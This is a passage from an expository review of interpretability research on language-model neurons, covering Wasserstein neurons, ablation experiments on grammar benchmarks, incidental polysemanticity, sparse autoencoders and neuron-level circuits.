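The Wasserstein ablation had two controls. One applied the same change to a random 1% of neurons, over ten draws. The other applied it to the neurons with the lowest WD, using as many as it took to raise perplexity by the same amount as the ablation did. This meant changing 20% of the neurons in Qwen, about 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

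The perplexity-matched control improves on the pruning experiments. If two ablations raise perplexity equally but harm different abilities, overall damage cannot explain the difference.

### What the grammar tests measure

Both grammar tests give a model pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, and only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

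*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs in 12 categories. One pair contrasts "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Other categories cover word order in questions, irregular verb forms, and ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies). Individual people agreed with the labels on 88.6% of the pairs they judged, so a score in the low eighties is not far below human performance.

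The other test, TSE, is narrower. It comes from Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, who generated about 350,000 pairs for three phenomena:

- **Subject–verb agreement**, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles", where "smile" would be wrong although "parents" is the nearer noun.
- **Reflexive pronouns**, as in "The senators embarrassed themselves", where "herself" would be wrong.
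- **Negative polarity items**, words such as "ever" that normally need a negation. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but the same sentence with "Most" is not.

By their counts, just over four-fifths of the pairs contain a relative clause, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims". Kong and colleagues score TSE as the share of all pairs a model gets right, so the score mostly reflects how well the model handles nouns and verbs in sentences with relative clauses.

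Both tests have known weaknesses. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP because its templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences are odd, but point out that both sentences in a pair are equally odd. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) found that agreement tests like TSE overestimate how consistently a model would conjugate arbitrary verbs. These criticisms matter more when a score of 84% is used to judge a model's grammar than when the same model's score on the same sentences changes a lot after an ablation.

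### Grammar suffers, but mostly one part of it

The table shows each model's accuracy, in per cent, before and after the ablations. The last row for each model is its average accuracy on eight tests that do not target grammar, which cover science questions, reading comprehension, common sense and truthfulness.

| Model | Test | Unaltered | Top 1% by WD | Perplexity-matched | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
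| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | Eight other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Eight other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Eight other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

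On TSE, changing only the negative values of 1% of the neurons lowered the scores of Llama and Mistral almost to chance, while the matched control, with 40 or 50 times as many neurons, slightly improved them.

On seven of the eight other tests, the matched control did more harm than the Wasserstein ablation in both models. The exception was TruthfulQA. Llama's score on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 53.4% to 48.6% with the Wasserstein ablation and to 38.1% with the matched control. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries for cases where one injury impairs one ability but largely spares another, and a second injury does the reverse.

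Qwen shows only half of this pattern. The Wasserstein ablation hurt grammar more than the matched control did, but only by 0.7 points on BLiMP and 3.8 on TSE. Of the eight other tests, each ablation did more harm than the other on four, and the averages are nearly the same. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the selectivity varies between models and emphasise the average over all three, but that average comes mostly from Llama and Mistral.

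The BLiMP scores also fell by only 2 to 5 points, much less than the TSE scores, so most of the grammatical ability that BLiMP tests survived. When Kong and colleagues ablated one group of four layers at a time in Llama, BLiMP scores fell most on ellipsis and subject–verb agreement, which can require a model to connect words that are far apart. This result and the large share of relative clauses in TSE suggest that "syntax" is too broad a name for what the neurons support, and that "connecting words across a sentence" would fit the results better.

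The same experiment showed that the early layers are the most sensitive, and that errors accumulated as the researchers ablated more groups of layers together, starting from the first. Ablating only the first four layers raised the error on negative polarity items by 20%. That result needs caution, because Marvin and Linzen found those items hard to interpret. The sentences in a pair differ not only in grammar but also in how common their word sequences are, and a model based only on counts of short word sequences chose the wrong sentence in 94% of the simplest pairs. But these items make up only about a tenth of TSE, so even going from all right to all wrong on them could explain no more than 10 points of Llama's 29-point fall.

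Results for individual words are consistent with a grammatical role. In ordinary Wikipedia text, the Wasserstein ablation made determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles harder for Llama to predict than the matched control did, after correction for the average difference between the two. The same was not true of nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The main results for Llama were also similar when the researchers chose neurons by MD, the measure that directly concerns similar inputs, instead of WD.

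Ablating any small group of very influential neurons in the early layers might harm long-distance agreement, whatever the shape of their outputs. The matched control doesn't rule this out, because it spreads its damage over thousands of neurons, while the Wasserstein ablation concentrates it in a few. A better control would ablate low-WD neurons that the model is known to depend on, matching the Wasserstein ablation in both perplexity and number of neurons.

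### Removing the sign and reversing it

Zeroing negative values could do harm for a dull reason. It changes the overall size of the layer's output, and later steps rescale vectors according to their size. Kong and colleagues therefore tried other changes to the activation function of the high-WD neurons:

- **Straightening the positive side**, by using ReLU there in place of SiLU's slight curve, made very little difference.
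- **Zeroing the positive side** did more damage than zeroing the negative side.
- **Reversing the sign of the negative outputs**, so that −0.27 becomes 0.27, did the most damage. With the change applied to the top 2% of neurons, Llama's perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277.

The reversal keeps the size of every output, so a change in size cannot explain the harm. The result is strong evidence that later layers depend on these negative values. The reversal also moves each output twice as far from its correct value as zeroing does. That alone would make it more harmful, but the increase in perplexity seems too large for distance to explain fully.

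But the reversal is weaker evidence that the neurons' purpose is to separate inputs. Outputs of −0.27 and −0.03 become 0.27 and 0.03, which are just as far apart, so the distinction survives. The model fails because its later weights receive that distinction with the wrong sign. Reversing a neuron that represented a single feature through its negative values, and had no special role for similar inputs, would presumably cause the same kind of failure.

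The damage from zeroing the positive side means that much of the high-WD neurons' contribution comes from positive values, so an account based only on negative values is incomplete.

### What individual neurons separate

Ablating thousands of neurons shows what they do together. To find out what a single neuron does, Kong and colleagues looked at the pairs of inputs that it separates most. Their main example is neuron 5176 in the second feed-forward layer of Pythia 1.4B. They sampled 2,000 tokens from Wikipedia text, formed 1,000 pairs, and ranked them by the distance between their outputs relative to the distance between their inputs.

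The ten highest-ranked pairs were mostly function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both outputs were negative but far apart. GELU brings the more negative value close to zero and leaves the other noticeably below zero, so the two still differ after activation.

Six more high-WD neurons in the same layer showed similarly clear patterns:

| Neuron | What its most separated pairs have in common |
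|---|---|
| 1168 | "and", set apart from many other words |
| 4093 | past-tense verb forms |
| 4457 | prepositions on one side, determiners on the other |
| 4606 | punctuation, set apart from other tokens |
| 5776 | numerals, set apart from other tokens |
| 6984 | determiners |

Function words and punctuation are common in any text, so some would appear among the top pairs by chance. The researchers therefore compared the share of each part of speech in a neuron's top 50 pairs with its share in the whole text, and found that particular categories were heavily over-represented. This does not show that the patterns are specific to Wasserstein neurons. Ordinary neurons in such an early layer might also separate determiners from other words, only less sharply, so a comparison with them would have been useful.

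The researchers also counted how often the most separated pairs have two negative outputs. Among the top 5% of neurons by MD in each layer of Pythia 1.4B, at least 30% of the pairs do, except in the first layer. The share is highest in the second layer. Pairs with two positive outputs are rare. In Llama, most of the top pairs have one positive and one negative output, although pairs with two negative outputs are more common in early layers than in later ones.

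Llama's layers with more of these negative pairs also suffered larger losses in grammar when the researchers ablated the layers one at a time. Kong and colleagues describe this correlation as suggestive rather than causal. Zeroing negative values gives both members of a negative pair the same output, while a pair with one positive value keeps part of its difference. The ablation therefore destroys more distinctions in layers with many negative pairs, whether or not those distinctions are especially important for grammar.

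### Could such orderly neurons still be in superposition?

These patterns fit poorly with the view that entangled neurons mix many unrelated features. If a neuron's irregular outputs came from, say, French text, dates and dogs, the pairs it separates most should have little in common with one another. Instead, one neuron picks out "and" and another picks out numerals. Such a neuron could have a high MD because it tracks one common property, and tracking one property does not require superposition. Kong and colleagues say that many Wasserstein neurons seem to make "relatively coherent, fine-grained syntactic distinctions".

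A defender of superposition could reply that the method is likely to miss other features. Superposition works best for features that are absent from most inputs. If a feature occurs in one token out of 10,000, a sample of 2,000 tokens has about an 80% chance of missing it. Neuron 5776 could respond to dozens of rare features as well as numerals, and the top pairs would still consist of numerals and other common tokens.

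I think this is a good defence of superposition, but it weakens the argument from WD, because a rare feature hardly affects the shape of the whole distribution. A feature in one token out of 10,000 would change WD by less than 0.01 even if it moved a neuron's output by ten standard deviations, while the WD of the entangled neuron in Llama-2-7B was 0.524. Many such features together could have a larger effect, but if common grammatical categories already account for the irregular shape, the shape is not evidence of the rare features.

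Another reply is that one neuron could use positive values for one group of words and negative values for another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes such a neuron in a model whose weights are mostly zero. Its pre-activation is high on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered", and strongly negative on "is" and "are". *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. That neuron promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" when its value is positive, and words such as "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when its value is negative.

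These examples show that a neuron can look orderly on one side of zero and do something else on the other, though neither comes from a study of Wasserstein neurons. They don't show why this happens. A model might pair two groups of words in one neuron to save space, as superposition theory predicts, or because the contrast between them is useful. Neuron 4457, which separates prepositions from determiners, looks more like a useful contrast.

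The defender could also use the crowding argument again to explain why "for" and "the" have similar vectors. Kong and colleagues measured how close the inputs were but did not test why, so we can't tell from their results whether crowding or shared features is the cause.

### How the neurons emerge during training

Both studies used Pythia's public checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at intervals during training, and found that the neurons become unusual early.

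Sawmya and colleagues followed one layer of Pythia-1.4B through 17 checkpoints. With the initial random weights, every neuron's output was close to Gaussian. Within 5,000 training steps, or about 10 billion tokens, some neurons had developed a very high WD, which then levelled off. Kong and colleagues examined the same layer position in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In most of these models, the neurons with the highest final WD had emerged within about 25,000 steps. The maximum WD was generally higher in larger models. In an earlier workshop paper, *Input differentiation via negative computation*, Kong, Ning and Shavit also reported that Wasserstein neurons are more prevalent and learn faster in larger models.

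The findings on the weights seem to conflict, probably because the two studies measured different things. Sawmya and colleagues found that high-WD neurons changed no more than others, while Kong and colleagues found that they changed more than average early on and much less afterwards.

Sawmya and colleagues measured how far each neuron's weight vector was from its starting point, relative to its original length. This distance depends on changes in both the vector's direction and its length. If one neuron's vector turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length, while another's turns by 41 degrees and grows by half, both end up about the same distance from where they began, although the first has turned further.

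Kong and colleagues compared each vector with itself 10,000 steps earlier and recorded only the change in direction, relative to the layer's average. This measures how fast the vector turned in each period. A neuron that turns quickly and then settles can have the same total change as one that turns steadily, so both findings can be true. Direction is the more informative measure for a neuron whose output depends on the exact angle between its weights and a small difference between inputs.

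Early consolidation fits a specialist that learns a basic distinction and keeps it. It also fits a neuron that came to represent several features early in training, so it does not strongly favour either account.

The link with grammar is more informative. Across checkpoints, the average WD of these neurons rose together with the model's TSE score, but many things improve early in training, so that correlation alone means little. Kong and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation at successive checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, using the same 5% of neurons each time. The ablation harmed grammar more at checkpoints where the neurons' WD was higher, while the random and perplexity-matched controls showed little or no such relationship. Part of the increase may occur because a model early in training has little grammar to lose. But the control ablations left grammar mostly intact even as the model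 learned more of it, so the model's grammar does seem to have come to depend on these neurons in particular.

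## The view that neurons mix meanings for other reasons, or mix less than supposed

Kong and colleagues describe entangled neurons as specialists, but their experiments do not show how often a language model's neurons mix unrelated features, or why. Other research shows that unrelated features can end up in the same neuron even when a layer has more neurons than it needs. A separate line of research finds that neurons in current models mix unrelated features less than the superposition account suggests.

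Both views weaken the argument that entangled neurons are evidence of superposition. If neurons can mix features even when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own, an entangled neuron is poor evidence of a shortage. If most neurons don't mix unrelated features, there is less for superposition to explain.

### Sharing a neuron by chance

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is that a network has more features than neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) add a second, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights happen to give two features the same neuron, and training then reinforces the overlap. They name two possible causes of this reinforcement, noise in the neurons and regularisation, which is a penalty in the training objective that keeps certain values small. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary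 report on the work, derives the regularisation case step by step.

The toy network in the report has $n$ features and $m$ neurons, with $m$ at least as large as $n$, so every feature could have its own neuron. Feature $i$ has an encoding $W_i$, a list of $m$ weights that determine its effect on each neuron. The network has to reproduce its input, and each training input contains exactly one feature. When that is feature $i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)$. Training minimises

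$$\sum_i\Big[(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2+\lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Big].$$

The first term is zero when the network reads each feature at its full strength. The second penalises false readings of absent features. The third, the regularisation term, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so favours encodings that use few neurons.

At the start, random weights spread every feature thinly over all the neurons. If one ignores interference between features and drops a constant factor, a positive weight $w$ in the encoding $W_i$ changes at the rate

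$$(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,w-\lambda.$$

The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for all weights, so a weight grows only if it exceeds the threshold $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.001 and the squared length of the encoding is 0.99, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.2 then grows at a rate of 0.001, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.0005. As the small weights disappear, the encoding's length gets closer to 1, which raises the threshold and removes more weights. After a training time of about $1/\lambda$, only one weight is left. It usually belongs to the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight for that feature.

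Two features can have the same winning neuron. For any given pair the probability is $1/m$, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is $n(n-1)/2m$. What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights:

- **If the signs are the same**, each feature causes a false reading of the other. Training shrinks both weights until at least one of the features loses the neuron.
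- **If the signs are opposite**, the false reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The network makes no error, so nothing in training pushes the features apart.

About half the collisions are harmless, which gives roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons at the end of training. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 of them in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks of these sizes and several in between, and the counts matched the formula fairly closely. Even with 16 neurons per feature, some unrelated features shared a neuron.

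Adding neurons is therefore a poor remedy for incidental polysemanticity. Superposition becomes unnecessary once a layer has as many neurons as features, but incidental polysemanticity persists until the number of neurons is on the order of the square of the number of features. In the example, the layer would need about 16,000 neurons to reduce the expected number of shared neurons to one.

Whether these shared neurons are a case of superposition depends on the definition. By the short definition they are not, because the layer has no more features than dimensions. But the two features have exactly opposite directions, which can satisfy the stricter definition that Shi and colleagues use. Their example has two features sharing one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, a ReLU readout accounts for about 99% of each one's variance. So the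 same geometry can result from too few dimensions or from chance. Even if researchers could measure the feature directions in a language model and found overlap, that alone would not show that the model had run out of dimensions.

### Would chance explain entangled neurons?

The toy network differs from a language model in ways that favour the result. Each input contains only one feature, so two features with opposite signs never cancel. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero in some cases, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that this was worth testing, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They also acknowledge that networks seldom use this form of regularisation, and that other factors, such as activation functions, do more to align features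 with neurons in modern models. The result proves that polysemanticity can arise without a shortage of neurons, but the report leaves open how much of the polysemanticity in a language model arises this way.

The researchers also suggest a way to separate features that share a neuron by accident. They would duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and resume training, hoping that each copy takes over one of the features. Success would not prove that the sharing was accidental, because an extra neuron would also help if the model had too few neurons for its features.

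A better test would be to retrain the same model from different random weights. If chance decided which features share a neuron, the pairs should change. The features in each pair should also have little to do with each other, which fits badly with the clearest examples from Kong and colleagues, such as the neuron in Pythia that separates prepositions from determiners. That neuron does tend to take different values for the two groups, as it would after a harmless collision, but a random process choosing among thousands of features would rarely pair two such closely related categories.

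### Mixing by rotation

Features can also share neurons without overlapping at all, as happens when two perpendicular directions are rotated by 45 degrees. To see what this does to the readings, suppose that a layer of two neurons stores feature A along $(1,0)$ and feature B along $(0,1)$, and rotate both directions with the matrix

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Feature A now has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature B the direction (−0.71, 0.71). The readings in the table are again the dot products of the layer's state with these directions.

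| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons respond to both features, but each feature can still be read exactly. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, by contrast, two features that occurred together were each read at half strength. The rotated layer needs no ReLU to remove false readings, and it works equally well for rare and common features.

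Rotating features can lose information when an activation function follows. If the layer applies a ReLU to each neuron, A and B together still give (0, 1.41). But B alone at twice the strength gives (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU also turns into (0, 1.41), so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases. Aligning features with neurons therefore helps the model where an activation function follows, and helps much less elsewhere.

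Free rotation is most likely in the residual stream, and so in the outputs of the down projection, which writes to it. But Sawmya and colleagues found few entangled neurons in the down projections of Llama-2-7B and many in the up and gate projections, so rotation probably does not cause the entanglement.

### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons mix features, for whatever reason, researchers can look for the features somewhere else. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to reproduce a model's vectors by way of a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. In its original form it computes

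$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad x\approx W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is a vector from the language model, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are constant offsets that the SAE learns. The entries of $f$ are called latents, and each latent's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is an estimate of one feature's direction. An SAE for Llama 3.1 8B might have eight latents for each of the 4,096 entries in the vector, or 32,768 in all. If the model does store many features in overlapping directions, each latent could in principle correspond to a single feature.

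SAEs reproduce the vectors imperfectly, and the remaining error has no interpretation. They can also split one feature of the model into several latents. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. So sensible descriptions of an SAE's latents are weak evidence that it has found the model's own features, and even weaker evidence that those features are in superposition.

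The case for SAEs also depends on their being better than neurons, which most researchers took for granted until recently. According to the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models had found evidence of polysemantic ones.

### A hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons with SAE latents used the wrong numbers. Those comparisons used the entries of a feed-forward layer's output, after the down projection, while Arora and colleagues used the activations that enter the down projection. The rotation example suggests that the activation function favors keeping these activations separate.

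They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. The task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and given "The athlete that the managers", it should prefer "like" to "likes". The score $d$ is the gap between the two verb forms in the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The faithfulness of a circuit is

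$$\frac{d_{\text{circuit}}-d_{\text{none}}}{d_{\text{model}}-d_{\text{none}}},$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the score of the intact model, $d_{\text{none}}$ the score with every unit of that kind ablated, and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ the score with every unit ablated except those in the circuit. If the three scores were 3.6 for the circuit, 4 for the model and 0 for none, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the score after ablating only the circuit. It should be near zero, since otherwise the circuit has left out other units that can do the job.

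The researchers estimated each unit's effect on $d$ from 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, built circuits from the units with the largest effects, and tested them on 40 new pairs. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the layers' outputs. When effects were estimated the usual way, circuits of SAE latents were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. With RelP, a newer method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, the two were about the same size. Of the model's more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures.

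The hundredfold difference is also a reason to be cautious about Sawmya and colleagues' broad definition of a neuron, which groups the rows of the down projection with those of the other two matrices.

The small circuits do not show that these neurons do only one thing. The main tests ablated a unit by replacing its value with its average over the sentences in the data, so the ablated neurons still supplied whatever those sentences had in common. The circuit is therefore the part of the model that carries the difference between singular and plural, and writing a verb at all may depend on many more neurons. The sentences also came from only four templates, so the tests could not detect whether a neuron in the circuit also responds to French text or to dates in other contexts.

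### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A second experiment by Arora and colleagues shows how a neuron's role in one task can differ from its behaviour elsewhere. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier work on another model had used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to find separate steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found similar steps using neurons. The circuit for this question had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

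For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer as expected from the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing just one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

These interventions are good evidence that individual neurons take part in identifiable steps. But the neurons' descriptions, which another system generated from their behaviour on text in general, often don't match their roles in those steps. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three that promote "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'". Both help the model answer this question, but neither is dedicated to the relevant city. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons because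 their descriptions made sense, so these neurons are not representative of the other 234.

### Small groups of neurons in ordinary text

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons without choosing the tasks in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each passage, they estimated how much every neuron affected the model's prediction of the next token, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than expected by chance, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups they call communities.

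Their tests compare the model's predictions before and after an ablation by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after. It is zero if nothing changes. A value of 0.7 means that the tokens the intact model expected have become about half as likely, on a geometric average.

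One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that help the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 random passages that end in "an". They set the ablated neurons to zero, which Arora and colleagues did not do in their main tests. They always kept four neurons in these layers that are important on a large share of all passages.

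| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six "an" neurons | 4.99 |
| All except the four general ones | 3.15 |
| All except the six "an" neurons and the four general ones | 0.053 |

Removing the six neurons made the expected words about 150 times less likely. Keeping only those six and the four general ones, out of 86,016 neurons in the six layers, left the predictions almost intact. Removing the six alone did more harm than removing all but these ten, which suggests that without the six, the other neurons push the model towards wrong words. For example, the intact model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", while the model without the six neurons continued it with "crucial".

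None of the six neurons is essential. On 100 passages where the community had passed the tests, removing any single member left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. The neuron in layer 14 could produce most of the community's effect alone, but two of the others together could replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. In communities as redundant as the first, a measure of one neuron at a time, such as WD or MD, will miss part of what the model is doing.

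### What the communities leave out

A community of at most 128 neurons counted as explaining a passage if it passed three tests for at least one layer. Removing the community had to change the prediction substantially, removing the whole layer except the general neurons had to do the same, and keeping the community while removing the rest had to change the prediction little. The communities explained 10.3% of new passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For 3.3% of passages, a single community explained at least 12 of the model's 32 layers.

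So almost nine in ten passages are still not covered, and the explanations for the rest are partial. Some of the gap is due to the method. For example, it looks only at the last token of each passage, so it misses computations that several tokens share. Shilov and colleagues therefore say that 10.3% is not an upper limit. They also say that many predictions may not depend on small groups of neurons.

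The covered passages are unrepresentative of what the model does. The researchers had another language model classify the communities, and it found that 42% were for common phrases such as "each other" and another 20% suppressed particular words. Grammar accounted for only 3% of the communities but 15% of the covered passages, while retrieval and computation accounted for about 3% of the passages. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model may set aside a few neurons for frequent computations with one exact answer, to protect them from interference. Superposition theory predicts much the same, since only rare features are worth packing together, so a model with separate neurons for "an" and entangled ones for marine biology would fit the theory well.

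Of the 20,339 passages where the full "an" community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". This shows that the community has one function, but not that each neuron in it does. At each setting, the clustering algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one community, so even a neuron that took part in ten computations would appear in only one. Shilov and colleagues list this as a limitation. It is the crucial one for the question of polysemanticity, because the method assumes that each neuron belongs to a single community, which is part of what it would need to show.

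Some of the neurons in these communities may be Wasserstein neurons, since the Wasserstein neurons in the ablations by Kong and colleagues also matter most for grammar. This would be easy to check by computing the Wasserstein distance (WD) of the neurons in the communities.

### Branches of one idea

Cammarata (2026) makes the most ambitious claim, in a long essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata is a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, where Shilov also worked, and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread that evidence.

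One piece of that evidence was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay. Another piece was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

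The essay proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The phrase and the letters look unrelated to anyone who hasn't watched the neuron develop.

Superposition theory predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated features in the same neurons. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones instead had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were in the improved network, which had the same size and training data and differed only in architecture. If this holds up, many of the neurons in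 that layer were uninterpretable because of poor design rather than a shortage of neurons.

For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values as separate poles, and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

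Counting poles separately also misses neurons that mix unrelated features by giving them opposite signs. In the toy network of Lecomte and colleagues, every shared neuron works this way, so each of its poles represents only one feature. Counting poles would therefore find no polysemanticity in a network where a quarter of the neurons were polysemantic.

It is also hard to say when two patterns are related, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two ideas. The patterns "iy" and "do it yourself" count as related only because of the steps between them. A blind test would help. Judges would see pairs of patterns, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, and try to tell which are which. How often the patterns occur together could also distinguish the accounts. Offshoots of one idea should often appear in the same texts, while superposition works best for features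 that rarely occur together.

Some neurons may seem to mix meanings because they respond to a word that has several. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that shared word forms confound measures of superposition. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money could combine two concepts or just detect the word.

According to the news report, the sceptics included Chris Potts of Stanford University, who thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

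### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence for Cammarata's view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-authored. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts. These experts are part of the trained model, unlike the pruned copies in Sparse Expansion.

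Tigges and colleagues traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Predictions of whether a neuron would fire in a passage, based on short descriptions written by AI agents, were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado".

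They also removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, and the model's loss, the quantity that training minimises, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's predictions. The descriptions also predict strong activations best, so weak responses to other features could be common without affecting either result much.

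That figure comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, finding how many neurons each model has to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. If each neuron stood for one property of the text, the largest model would be using about 286,000 properties to predict one token. It seems more likely that many neurons contribute to the same property, each neuron contributes to several, or both.

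The same study found that the neurons inside experts are unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. When the researchers ignored the router in two mixture-of-experts models and sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. A neuron can therefore appear to have one meaning because something has already sorted its inputs. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Sorting by a router also cannot explain Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

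## What the shape of a neuron's output distribution can show

The output histograms of entangled neurons are far from a bell curve, and any account of these neurons has to explain why, whether they mix many features or specialise in a few. Sawmya and colleagues take this irregularity as a sign that a neuron must handle many features. Basic statistics suggests something close to the opposite, because adding up many independent quantities usually produces a bell curve.

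### Many small features make a bell curve

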